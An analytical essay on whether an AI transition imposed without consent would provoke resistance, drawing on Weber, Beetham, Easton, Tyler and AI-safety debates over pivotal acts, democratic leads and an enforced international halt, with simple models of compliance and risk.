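# Perceived legitimacy, compliance and resistance in an imposed AI transition

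## What an imposed AI transition is, and what perceived legitimacy means

An imposed AI transition is a move to very powerful artificial intelligence in which some actors set the pace, terms or limits without the consent of the people or states that have to live with the result. Very powerful AI here means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, well enough to shift the balance of economic and military power. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether anyone should ever attempt an imposed transition. One argument against it is that people or states who think someone has illegitimately forced the transition on them will withhold compliance, obstruct, sabotage, rebel, or speed up their own AI programmes, making the transition less safe. If that is true, legitimacy matters for stability as well as for ethics, so even a ruler with no interest in justice has a reason to care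 about it.

An AI transition is imposed if the people it affects have not consented to it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a power, that it has the right to rule or decide. People can accept a power as legitimate without consenting to its decisions. Hardly anyone has ever consented to an interest rate, for example, yet most people accept their central bank's right to set one. Being consulted does not guarantee perceived legitimacy either, since voters who lose a referendum sometimes go on denying that the winners had any right to hold it. Evidence that a transition was imposed is therefore not enough to show that people see it as illegitimate. That claim needs a separate argument, which may hold for some kinds of imposition better than for others.

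### Four ways to impose a transition

The steering actor is the company, state, coalition or body that sets the terms of the transition. Four scenarios differ in who that actor is and who becomes subject to it.

Companies might build very powerful AI without any public decision in favour of it. Private firms would then steer the transition, and nearly everyone else would be subject to them, including workers whose jobs change, governments that learn of a new capability only after it exists, and people in countries whose regulators have no power over the firms. The firms change the conditions these people live under and leave them to adapt, without giving them orders.

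A state or a single project might gain a decisive lead and then dictate terms. A decisive lead is an AI advantage large enough for its holder to overrule all rivals. Other governments would become subject to the leader, and so, indirectly, would their populations. The leader's own citizens may be in much the same position if a company or a small group of officials runs the project without answering to a legislature.

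A coalition of states might enforce a halt to AI development, or limits on it, against states that refuse to join. Those states' governments, AI firms and researchers would face inspections, sanctions or force. If coalition members kept their own rules, they would live under the same limits, which would give them an argument for their fairness that a dominant state or a firm racing ahead lacks.

Lastly, a single group, such as a laboratory or a faction inside a government, might take one action that stops everyone else from building such systems, with no mandate and perhaps no warning. Everyone else would be subject to the group, including the government on whose territory it works. The relation is unusual because the group can take away others' option to build these systems without ever giving an order.

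### Weber: legitimacy as a belief of the ruled

Discussions of such relations usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. His *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is narrower, because it requires commands that a given group of people is likely to obey. A monopolist who can dictate prices has power without authority, as does a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel. The bank acquires authority once its managers can give the others orders, claim obedience regardless of what the orders say, and supervise how the others carry them out. Weber added that the transition from power to authority is gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

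This distinction separates the four scenarios fairly well. A state with a decisive lead that tells other governments which data centres to close is issuing commands, and so is a coalition that enforces a ceiling. A company that builds very powerful AI and sells it on terms nobody can realistically refuse is in the same position as the bank before it began giving orders. People can still think that the company had no right to decide for them, but they have no command to disobey, so "non-compliance" has to mean something like refusing to use the product, blocking its construction or pressing the state to intervene.

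Compliance, meaning doing what a rule or decision requires for whatever reason, is poor evidence of perceived legitimacy. Weber listed habit, calculation of advantage, affection and ideals among the motives for obeying commands. He also noted that whole groups may simulate loyalty for opportunistic reasons, and that people may submit out of weakness and helplessness because they have no acceptable alternative. Obedience from fear of punishment would count as calculation or, where resistance is hopeless, as submission for lack of an alternative. A population could therefore comply with an imposed AI regime for years without believing that it had the right to rule them.

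Weber thought that custom, advantage, affection and ideals, even together, are too unreliable a basis for a system of authority. He thought such systems normally also rest on a belief in their legitimacy, and he concluded from experience that every one of them tries to cultivate this belief. This is evidence of what rulers think they need. Whether the belief changes behaviour, and by how much, is an empirical question.

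He then classified systems of authority by the kind of claim they make:

- Traditional authority rests on belief in the sanctity of long-standing custom. People owe personal loyalty to a chief, who is himself bound by tradition.
- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's exceptional heroism, sanctity or example.
- Legal (or legal-rational) authority rests on belief in the legality of a set of rules. People obey the impersonal order, and obey an official only within the scope of the office.

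Weber presented these as pure types, which historical cases usually mix. The traditional type hardly applies to an AI transition, since there are no long-standing customs about who may build such systems. A coalition acting under a treaty would claim legal authority, as would an elected government. A celebrated founder or a scientist known for foresight might draw on something closer to charisma, which Weber considered fragile. A charismatic leader is likely to lose his authority after a long run without success, and above all if he fails to benefit his followers; Chinese emperors had to do public penance for droughts and floods. A steering actor whose standing rested on seeming to understand AI better than anyone else would be similarly vulnerable to its first serious accident.

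### Beetham's objection

Most twentieth-century social scientists followed Weber in treating legitimacy as only the belief in legitimacy. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the British political theorist David Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He first objected to what later writers made of the definition. If legitimacy is just a belief, and rulers can produce beliefs by propaganda, then rulers control their own legitimacy. By that logic, Beetham observed, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor, not because anything was wrong with how they ruled.

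A defender of Weber can reply that beliefs are grounded in how a regime behaves, and that the error belongs to Weber's followers. Beetham had some sympathy with this reply but thought it did not remove the main fault. In his view, power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. His example is the British electoral system. Voters still believed that elections should represent them, while first-past-the-post rules delivered results further and further from the votes cast. The system was losing legitimacy before anyone said so in public, and a survey that asked people whether they thought it legitimate would have missed the change.

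He replaced the single belief with three criteria. Power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, that people can justify those rules by beliefs that the dominant and the subordinate share, and that the subordinate express consent through actions such as voting, swearing allegiance or making an agreement. Breach of the rules is called illegitimacy, a gap between the rules and shared beliefs is a legitimacy deficit, and withdrawal of consent is delegitimation. Each failure is a matter of degree.

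A company that builds very powerful AI may well break no law, and so meet Beetham's requirement on rules. Justification is harder, because Beetham held that the rules must give power to people with the appropriate qualities for it, and that the structure of power must serve a recognisably general interest. A company can argue that its products benefit everyone, and the argument will persuade some people. Consent is also doubtful, even though Beetham counted entering into a contract as an expression of consent, including when the motive is pure self-interest, and a firm with hundreds of millions of customers has many contracts. Whether an act expresses consent depends on how a society's conventions understand it. It would be a stretch to read a software subscription as agreement that the seller may reorder the economy, and people who never subscribed have agreed to nothing.

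The enforced halt looks different because a government that has refused to sign a treaty does not share its rules. The coalition therefore cannot appeal to legality in terms the holdout accepts, and the holdout has by definition not consented. Legitimacy then depends on shared belief. If both sides think that very powerful AI might kill a large part of humanity, the coalition can at least justify the limit in terms the holdout recognises. If the holdout's leaders think the danger is a pretext for keeping them weak, the two sides have no shared belief on which to base a justification. The problem is worse for a group that stops everyone else by a single unilateral act, because such a group would probably also break its own country's law. When a state with a decisive lead dictates terms, the closest match on Beetham's list of kinds of power that lack some element of legitimacy is conquest.

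The causal argument here depends on perceived legitimacy, because it concerns what people will do, and people act on what they believe, including beliefs that an observer thinks ill-founded. Beetham concluded that asking people whether they believe a power is legitimate is the wrong way to study legitimacy, since the evidence about rules, shared beliefs and acts of consent is public. That goes too far for this argument, but his criteria help predict where the belief is likely to break down. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a briefing from a research service on governance and development, concludes that anyone using his scheme has to look at both perceptions and actions.

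### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Philosophers usually use "legitimacy" in a normative sense, to mean that a power has the right to rule, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative concept, which refers to some benchmark of justification, from a descriptive one, which refers to people's beliefs. A state is an effective authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people acquiesce, even if it does not have that right.

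Beetham mentions the rule of Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran as a case where a ruler's right to rule and people's belief in that right can differ. Someone who regards all religious belief as rationally indefensible must conclude that a claim to rule based on it confers no right, but still cannot understand Khomeini's legitimacy in Iran without knowing what Iranians believed.

An authority can also be legitimate without being seen as legitimate, and an enforced AI halt could be an example. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate over people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Suppose that the danger from very powerful AI is real and that the coalition judges it more accurately than the holdout does. If we stretch Raz's test from persons to states, the coalition then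 has a fair claim to legitimate authority. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent, so on his view the coalition has no such authority, even on the same facts. We can't tell from either verdict what the population of the holdout state will think. They may see the coalition as a foreign bully, and if so the causal argument applies to them even if the coalition fully passes Raz's test.

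Perceptions of legitimacy can reflect how just an arrangement actually is. The Encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby for the point that oppressed minorities often do not see political institutions as legitimate because they perceive, rightly, that the social order is unjust. When people doubt a transition's legitimacy because its terms are unjust, a steering actor cannot expect to change their minds with better messaging while leaving those terms as they are.

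### Support for an institution and support for its latest results

People can dislike a decision and still accept the institution that made it. In the 1960s, the American political scientist David Easton distinguished specific from diffuse support, and he defended the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (Easton, 1975). Specific support depends on how satisfied people are with what an institution and its officials are currently delivering. Diffuse support is a more durable attachment to the institution itself, and belief in its legitimacy is one form of it. Easton's example was the Watergate scandal, which had threatened confidence in both the president and the office. He thought that moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, though a small change in wording, could be traumatic for a political system.

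Researchers have studied diffuse support mainly in the US Supreme Court, because the Court has neither an electorate nor an army and seems to need such support more than most bodies do. Diffuse support has been hard to measure from the start. In the 1960s Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus asked Americans whether the Court was competent, impartial and trustworthy, and took the answers as diffuse support. Easton pointed out that a rival classification would treat these answers as performance ratings, which would help to explain why they correlated so strongly with people's views on policy. Later surveys ask instead whether people would leave the institution's powers alone. Respondents rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that justices who consistently make unpopular decisions should lose their posts, or that the Court ought to be less independent and listen more to the people. Disagreement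 counts as diffuse support. To measure specific support, researchers ask people to rate the Court's performance; Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, propose an index of three such questions.

Scholars disagree about whether bad results eventually weaken people's deeper attachment to an institution. Some think they mostly do not. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled a presidential election, did little lasting damage to how citizens viewed the Court's role. *Change in institutional support for the US supreme court* argues that a "reservoir of goodwill", maintained partly by the symbols of judicial authority, keeps disappointment from reducing the Court's legitimacy. Davis and Hitt reply that a survey experiment showing people one unwelcome ruling could hardly be expected to shake a loyalty formed over decades. They compare citizens to sports fans, who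 tolerate many defeats but start to drift away if the losing never ends or the rules seem to favour the other team. In their surveys, Republicans consistently show more diffuse support for the Court than Democrats, after a run of major rulings that went the Republicans' way. Even so, Davis and Hitt think the remaining support is probably enough to protect the Court from reform.

All of this concerns an old court in one country, and most actors steering an AI transition would be nothing like it. An AI company or a newly formed enforcement coalition has had no time to build up diffuse support, so it would probably have to rely on specific support, which depends on its results. An established government that steers the transition itself could rely on diffuse support it had already built up, but might use it up. Easton also gave a warning that applies to interpreting protest against AI. He wrote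 that if the Iowa legislature had passed a law that people vehemently opposed and ignored, hostile answers to survey questions about compliance would not necessarily have shown low diffuse support for the legislature. Similarly, residents who fight a data centre may have no objection to the state that licensed it.

### Legitimate to whom?

In each of the four scenarios, "the ruled" are several groups with different beliefs, although the discussion so far has treated them as one. Weber distinguished a ruler's subjects from his staff, the officials and guards who carry out his commands. He noted that a ruler whose staff share his interests, and whose subjects are helpless, can drop any pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects. Even then, how he justifies his position to his staff shapes the whole system. In an AI project the staff would be engineers, security personnel and civil servants,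 some of whom could leak information, strike or refuse orders.

Citizens of the same country also disagree about legitimacy, as Americans have over the Supreme Court, but the widest gap is likely to be between citizens and foreigners. Suppose that a democratic government wins an election on a promise to build very powerful AI first, does so, and then dictates terms to other countries. Its voters can point to legality, shared beliefs and a recent act of consent. Foreigners had no vote, live under other laws, and may share none of the beliefs that justify the policy at home. Beetham observed that rulers use displays of consent to confirm their legitimacy to third parties, but a foreign government told to shut down its laboratories is no longer a third party, because it is now subject to a power it never consented to.

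An action that raises legitimacy with one of these audiences can lower it with another. A coalition that exempts a reluctant state to win its agreement may persuade its own members that the limits are unfair. A company that hands control of its most capable systems to its home government might reassure that country's citizens and alarm everyone else's. An opinion poll that finds support for the steering actor in its own country is therefore weak evidence about whether rival states will comply, which matters because rival governments have AI programmes they could speed up.

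## The argument that an imposed transition would be less safe, and the case for imposing one anyway

Rival governments speeding up their AI programmes are one of several ways in which an imposed transition could go wrong. Spelled out, the argument that it would be less safe has five premises:

1. People who see the steering actor as illegitimate comply less with what it asks of them.
2. Some of them resist actively. They may obstruct the transition, which means delaying or blocking it by lawful or non-violent means such as lawsuits, strikes and site occupations. They may sabotage it by deliberately damaging or disrupting a project. In the extreme they may take up arms.
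3. Rival states sabotage the leader's project or start arms racing, speeding up their own development because each fears the other's lead.
4. The steering actor cannot cheaply suppress this resistance.
5. The resistance makes the development of very powerful AI less safe.

The first three premises describe separate kinds of trouble, and the argument requires only one of them to be true. The last two must both hold, whatever the trouble is. Showing that citizens never rebel would therefore leave most of the argument intact, but showing that all resistance is harmless would refute it entirely.

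The claim about compliance would be false if people went on obeying out of habit, advantage or fear, the other motives Weber listed. It would be true but unimportant if the actor steering the transition hardly needed anyone's compliance. A company with willing investors and engineers and a power supply can train a model while most of the public disapproves. A coalition enforcing a halt needs far more cooperation, since it has to know what thousands of researchers are doing. Active resistance would be rare if each discontented person hoped others would take the risks, or if nobody noticed the transition until it was over.

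The claim about rival states requires that a rival race harder, or turn to sabotage, because it thinks the leader has no right to decide for it. The claim would fail if rivals would race just as hard in any case, because very powerful AI promises wealth and military strength. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons even though they were allies of the United States. The claim about suppression would be false if the steering actor's lead were big enough, or if AI made policing easy. And resistance might make development safer if it mostly slowed down reckless developers.

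### Critch and Ngo on backlash

Much of this argument comes from a dispute about private laboratories. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticised a plan he had heard from at least a dozen people who meant it seriously. Under this plan, a company would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a human at all intellectual work) and use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single action large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

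Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agreed with the plan's premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he did not think it followed that one company should use force, and he thought that merely intending to do so would cause damage long before any act. Competitors would take more risks as they raced to keep some control over the future. Employees who changed jobs would spread news of the plan, and people at other companies might fear for their physical safety. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate an adversarial stance towards everyone else, and those people would come to distrust one another. If the team obtained a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

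These are predictions, and Critch offered no cases. By his own account the successful laboratories did not espouse the plan, so nobody could observe its effect on their rivals. He was also describing fear as much as a judgement about rights, since a company might race against a rival it expected to attack its data centres whatever it thought of the rival's authority. His claim that "it matters who does things" is more directly about legitimacy. He favoured humanity developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance against a runaway AI or an irresponsible state, but objected to AGI companies planning it. He thought they should instead show influential outsiders what their systems could do and so win support for regulation. A reader complained that "legitimate", Critch's word for these regulatory efforts, combined several different complaints. Critch agreed, and wrote of "a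 broader base of consensual actors" instead.

Other readers doubted that outsiders would help, and one called this the biggest crux. People who favour a pivotal act picture a world like the present one, in which most organisations do not worry about extinction. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot make the United Nations care.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that several states and companies could each carry out part of the same change. His simplified example was a much more secure internet combined with a network of devices that disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn of extinction by AI, replied that somebody would still have to monitor every computer in the world and use violence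 against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less scary only because it was vague. Yudkowsky had a point, since dividing the work does not remove the coercion. Dividing it may still change how people see the coercion, because the countries that take part will have agreed, but countries that refuse would still be coerced.

Two years later, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) extended the warning from laboratories to everyone who campaigns about AI risk. Ngo argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control which values AI systems acquire. He also argued that other people defend themselves against this kind of behaviour. Outsiders cannot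 easily tell sincere motives from selfish ones, so they often judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power, even if the arguments for it are good. He expected power struggles over AI to grow, because more people will realise that control over AI is an important kind of power, and some of those who then join in will be extremely good at winning.

Ngo also described a self-reinforcing loop. People who think it is their job to ensure a good outcome are inclined to control others, who might otherwise spoil the plan. The others resist, which worries the planners, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance. Ngo advised people to look for contributions that make things go better if the wider world cooperates, and to put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing safeguards against concentrated power.

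Ngo's examples of backlash were public criticism, hostile journalism and a growing movement for open-source AI. These are much milder than sabotage, and he warned that people easily overrate the effect of bad publicity. Critics also pointed out that he worked at OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than its opponents in the safety community. His reply to a different objection, about MIRI, is more informative. He said that MIRI's hopes for a pivotal act had set off few of the world's defences because that kind of power was too weird. If so, plans to impose a transition may have escaped serious resistance so far only because few powerful people believed in them, and that protection will weaken as governments start to take very powerful AI seriously.

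Even where there is backlash, power-seeking may not be the cause, because a movement that wants to restrict a profitable industry will make enemies however modestly it behaves. One commenter under *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* called the post basically irrelevant to how AI safety should act. The commenter argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially so thoroughly that any prominent issue will become polarised unless the electoral system changes. On this view, AI safety would have become polarised whatever its advocates did, and they face a trade-off between making the issue prominent and getting laws passed. If the commenter is right, behaving more legitimately would reduce domestic backlash less than Ngo hoped. The objection has little bearing on how foreign governments would react to an order to stop.

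### The case for imposing a transition anyway

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, which Critch quoted at length, that even if a careful group built an AGI it could control, a less careful laboratory could destroy the world six months later. In his view, burning all the GPUs (the chips used to train AI) would prevent this, but using AI to improve public debate would not. He concluded that no "weak" pivotal act exists, because an AI able to stop everyone else from building AGI must be powerful, so weakness cannot make it safe.

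Other writers have supported parts of this argument. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, suggests that a handful of governments might each control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and survive for a while, but not indefinitely. Critics of pivotal acts sometimes say that single heroic deeds never settle complicated situations. *Pivotal acts means something specific* replies that AGI is new in history, and that people relying on such a general rule would have no warning when they reached the exception.

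Yudkowsky did not deny that such an act would frighten people. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about it. If the alternative is that everyone dies, a furious world is the better outcome, and resistance matters only if it would make the act fail.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was asking for a treaty. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him telling the New York Times that anything less than an effective international treaty shutting AI down would be a "sad little consolation prize". Some people who also want AI development to stop still hold his older plan for a pivotal act against him. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called it a coup in an autumn 2026 debate, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. Liron Shapira, who hosted and published the debate, thought that Yudkowsky would probably have involved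 more people as he got further along. Elmore's criticism is slight evidence for Critch's prediction that planning a pivotal act alienates possible allies, though she had other complaints about Yudkowsky too.

Advocates of a democratic lead in AI want states to impose the transition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up fast and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that a healthy American lead would leave room to get safety right, and that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that the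 United States was going to win. Both expected resistance, and planned to overcome it by offering benefits or making it futile.

Rivals have to decide whether to race while the coalition is still pulling ahead, when they have already been denied chips but only promised a share of the benefits. By September 2026, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and xAI were calling for the industry to "pace" AI development. A leader that slows down loses some of its lead, so it can pace development and stay ahead only if its rivals also slow down or are far behind.

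In September 2026, Andrea Miotti of the non-profit ControlAI argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence at home, and the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" its development everywhere else, starting with bilateral agreements. That month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban it in the UK, and two American legislators announced their own bill.

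A ban that passes a legislature has much of the legality and consent that a pivotal act lacks, although only in the country that passes it. It might also be popular there. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported a poll in which about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The pollsters released it alongside an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence and scientific consensus that it will be safe. The letter does not make public buy-in a condition for imposing the ban.

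### Enforcing a halt on states that have not agreed

MIRI's staff have written the most detailed plan for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than it took to train several well-known models. They would also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country, including those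 that refuse to join.

According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, signatories would have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so. If there were credible evidence that a state or other actor was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and visa bans and, in extreme cases, use targeted cyber or military action. They would have to explain publicly why they were using force, limit the damage, and stop when the prohibited work stopped. The duty to stop partly guards against Ngo's loop, because it ties coercion to a particular activity instead of letting it grow with the enforcers' anxiety.

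Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the worry about resistance in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a government that understood the danger would want to join because no leader wants to die, and they note that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. A government that did not understand would face an alliance of powers that saw any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, and would probably not challenge them. In their view, force would be a last resort, and the allies should announce it clearly in advance so that nobody miscalculates.

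The first of these answers depends on how great leaders think the danger is. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that a government might be reckless enough to proceed if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse. But Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and build part of their case on that figure. A leader who accepted it would face a gamble similar to the one Soares and Yudkowsky concede some states might take. The halt therefore requires either that leaders be more pessimistic than many experts or that there be enough force to deter those who aren't.

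The precedents for using force are weaker than advocates suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025, and Yudkowsky had earlier pointed to Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. A commenter under a copy of his 2023 article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that the Osirak attack was unlawful and that no treaty had sanctioned it. Iraq and Iran had also signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither strike is an example of enforcing a treaty's limits on a state that never accepted them. Israel, India and Pakistan had not signed it, and they built nuclear weapons without anyone taking military action against them.

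Some of the plan's features could also reduce its perceived legitimacy. Initially, and perhaps permanently, the United States and China would be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, which the authors defend on grounds of speed and flexibility. Every other country would live under rules that these two could rewrite. Verification would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, who would come from the perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people whose careers the agreement would restrict. The first premise, that people who deny a power's right to rule comply less, could hurt an enforced halt most here, because researchers who think the restrictions are unjustified have little reason to report a colleague.

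### What counts as less safe

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that an imposed transition would be less safe than the same transition would be if everyone agreed to it. Advocates of imposition usually reply that universal agreement is not an available option. Scher and colleagues make this reply to critics who fear that the agreement they propose would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that governments could misuse its controls, but argue that on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. On this view, both courses would impose a transition on people who had not agreed to it.

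Some simple algebra shows why the two sides find it so hard to agree. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if nobody tries to impose a transition, s the risk if an attempt succeeds, f the risk if an attempt fails, and q the chance of success. The attempt lowers the overall risk if qs + (1 − q)f < r, or equivalently if q > (f − r)/(f − s). Resistance makes success less likely and failure more dangerous. Suppose that r is 10%, s is 1%, and a failed attempt adds five points of risk, so that f is 15%. The attempt then needs a better than about 36% chance of success to lower the overall risk. If r is 90% and f is 95%, with s unchanged, it needs a chance of just over 5%.

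People who think catastrophe is almost certain will care little about backlash, since it can't make things much worse, but those who put the risk near 10% have good reason to be deterred by it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. At that level of risk, with the same assumptions about success and failure, an imposed slowdown would need more than about a 9% chance of success to be worthwhile. Christiano wants a pause in improving the most advanced AI algorithms, but he worries that thieves would steal the systems of any laboratory that slowed down, which would make a slowdown less likely to work.

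An enforced halt might end a race, although the argument so far treats racing as a result of imposition. States race partly because each fears what the other will do with a lead. A halt removes some of that fear if it also binds the enforcers and their rivals can verify that they comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede America's technological lead. A coalition that seeks a decisive lead cannot offer its rivals the same reassurance. It is therefore much more plausible that rivals would race in response to a democratic lead or a planned pivotal act than in response to a halt that applies to everyone.

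A threat to impose a transition can also provoke more resistance than a transition that has already been imposed. Someone who learns that a laboratory plans to destroy all rival hardware still has the hardware, money and time to act first, and may have none of these afterwards. This gives the planner a reason for secrecy, but the plan will be hard to keep secret if, as Critch expected, staff take it with them when they leave. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, want the threats that enforce a halt to be as clear as possible. Both positions can make sense, because the targets have different options. A government can avoid an attack on its data centres to enforce a treaty by not building superintelligence, whereas a rival laboratory can protect itself from a pivotal act only by acting first. A threat of force is more likely to produce compliance when complying keeps the target safe and the target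 believes that it will. That belief may be hard to sustain if two powerful states can change the treaty's limits whenever they agree to.

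## How belief in legitimacy affects compliance, and by how much

The first premise of the argument against imposing a transition is that people comply less with a power they see as illegitimate. How much less depends on their other reasons for complying. Suppose that a person complies with a rule if

L + pF ≥ c

Here L is the duty the person feels to obey, p the chance that the authority catches a rule-breaker, F the penalty, and c the cost of complying. L, F and c are in the same units, so L is the largest cost the person would bear out of duty alone. pF is the expected penalty, which represents the calculation of advantage that Weber listed among the motives for obedience.

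Suppose c varies evenly across a population from 0 to 100, L is 20 for everyone, and the authority catches one rule-breaker in ten (p = 0.1) and fines them 200. The expected penalty is then 20, so everyone whose c is 40 or less complies, which is 40% of the population. If people stop believing that the authority has any right to rule, L falls to 0 and only 20% comply. The authority could get back to 40% by doubling p to 0.2, which could mean hiring twice as many inspectors, or by doubling the fine, if people can pay it.

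These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how costs vary between people. Losing legitimacy changes nothing if complying costs nobody more than 20, because the fines alone make everyone comply, or if it costs everybody more than 40, because nobody complied in the first place. Legitimacy matters most when many people have costs that duty and fear together only just outweigh. L can also be negative, since some people feel a duty to defy a power they regard as a usurper. If L falls to −10 in the example, compliance drops to 10%.

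### Quasi-voluntary compliance

The rule so far assumes that each person's sense of duty doesn't depend on what other people do, but among taxpayers it does. The American political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied how rulers raise taxes and armies, described what she called quasi-voluntary compliance. People comply willingly as long as the ruler keeps its promises and others comply too, and those who don't comply face penalties. The penalties deter cheats and reassure everyone else that they aren't being taken advantage of.

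In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) expect people who accept a government as rightful to comply with it more, for example by paying taxes and enlisting in the military, and to give more help that is purely voluntary, such as voting and solving community problems.

A small change to the rule makes each person's compliance depend on how many others comply. Let felt duty be half the percentage of people who comply, so that L is 20 when 40% do. Compliance still starts at 40%, because 40 = 0.5 × 40 + 20. Suppose the ruler breaks a promise and everyone's sense of duty drops by 10. If people ignored one another, compliance would fall to 30%. But each defection weakens other people's sense of duty, which leads to more defections, and compliance settles at 20%. This feedback also doubles the effect of enforcement, so raising the expected penalty by 10 lifts compliance from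 40% to 60%.

Experiments support the idea that people watch what others do. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The group does best if everybody gives everything, but each player does best by giving nothing. According to *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020), players around the world typically cooperate a lot at first, but if nobody can punish free riders, cooperation declines as contributors become discouraged or angry.

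An AI regime that exempts one favoured company from inspections may therefore lose more than that company's compliance.

### What surveys can show

Most of the evidence on whether legitimacy changes behaviour comes from research on police and courts. In spring 1984 the American psychologist Tom Tyler had interviewers telephone a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. They asked people about their views of the police and courts, how far they obeyed the law, and their dealings with the authorities in the past year. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler reported that the belief that an act was morally wrong had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by the legitimacy of the authorities. Both mattered independently of how likely people thought they were to be caught and punished.

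Later surveys gave similar results. The review *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* describes a study of New Yorkers in which the perceived legitimacy of the police influenced behaviour more than the risk of punishment did. It also describes a national survey in which legitimacy influenced behaviour but the risk of punishment did not.

Tyler's ranking poses a problem for AI regulators. People refrain from theft mainly because they think it is wrong, so the law has to do little to make them comply. Tyler noted that parts of the American public see nothing wrong in copying software or ignoring parking rules, even though both are illegal. Training an AI model with more computing power than the law permits will probably seem more like a parking offence than theft. Until people come to see it as wrong in itself, a regulator has to rely on penalties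 and its own legitimacy.

The effect is modest. A 2019 meta-analysis of 196 correlations from 64 studies found a correlation of 0.47 between believing that the authorities treat citizens fairly and seeing them as legitimate, but only 0.14 between seeing them as legitimate and complying with the law. If a population is split in half by how legitimate people think the police are, and half of the whole population complies, a correlation of 0.14 implies that about 57% of the half who see the police as more legitimate comply, against 43% of the other half. If 90% comply overall, the figures are about 94% and 86%.

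This gap is far smaller than the one in the worked example, where compliance halved, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The correlation describes differences among people who mostly live under a working legal system, many of whom think reasonably well of the police. It is weak evidence of what would happen if a whole population concluded that its rulers were usurpers. The studies also measured legitimacy as a mixture of felt obligation and general trust, and some measured compliance by asking people what they intended to do.

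#### Does legitimacy cause the compliance?

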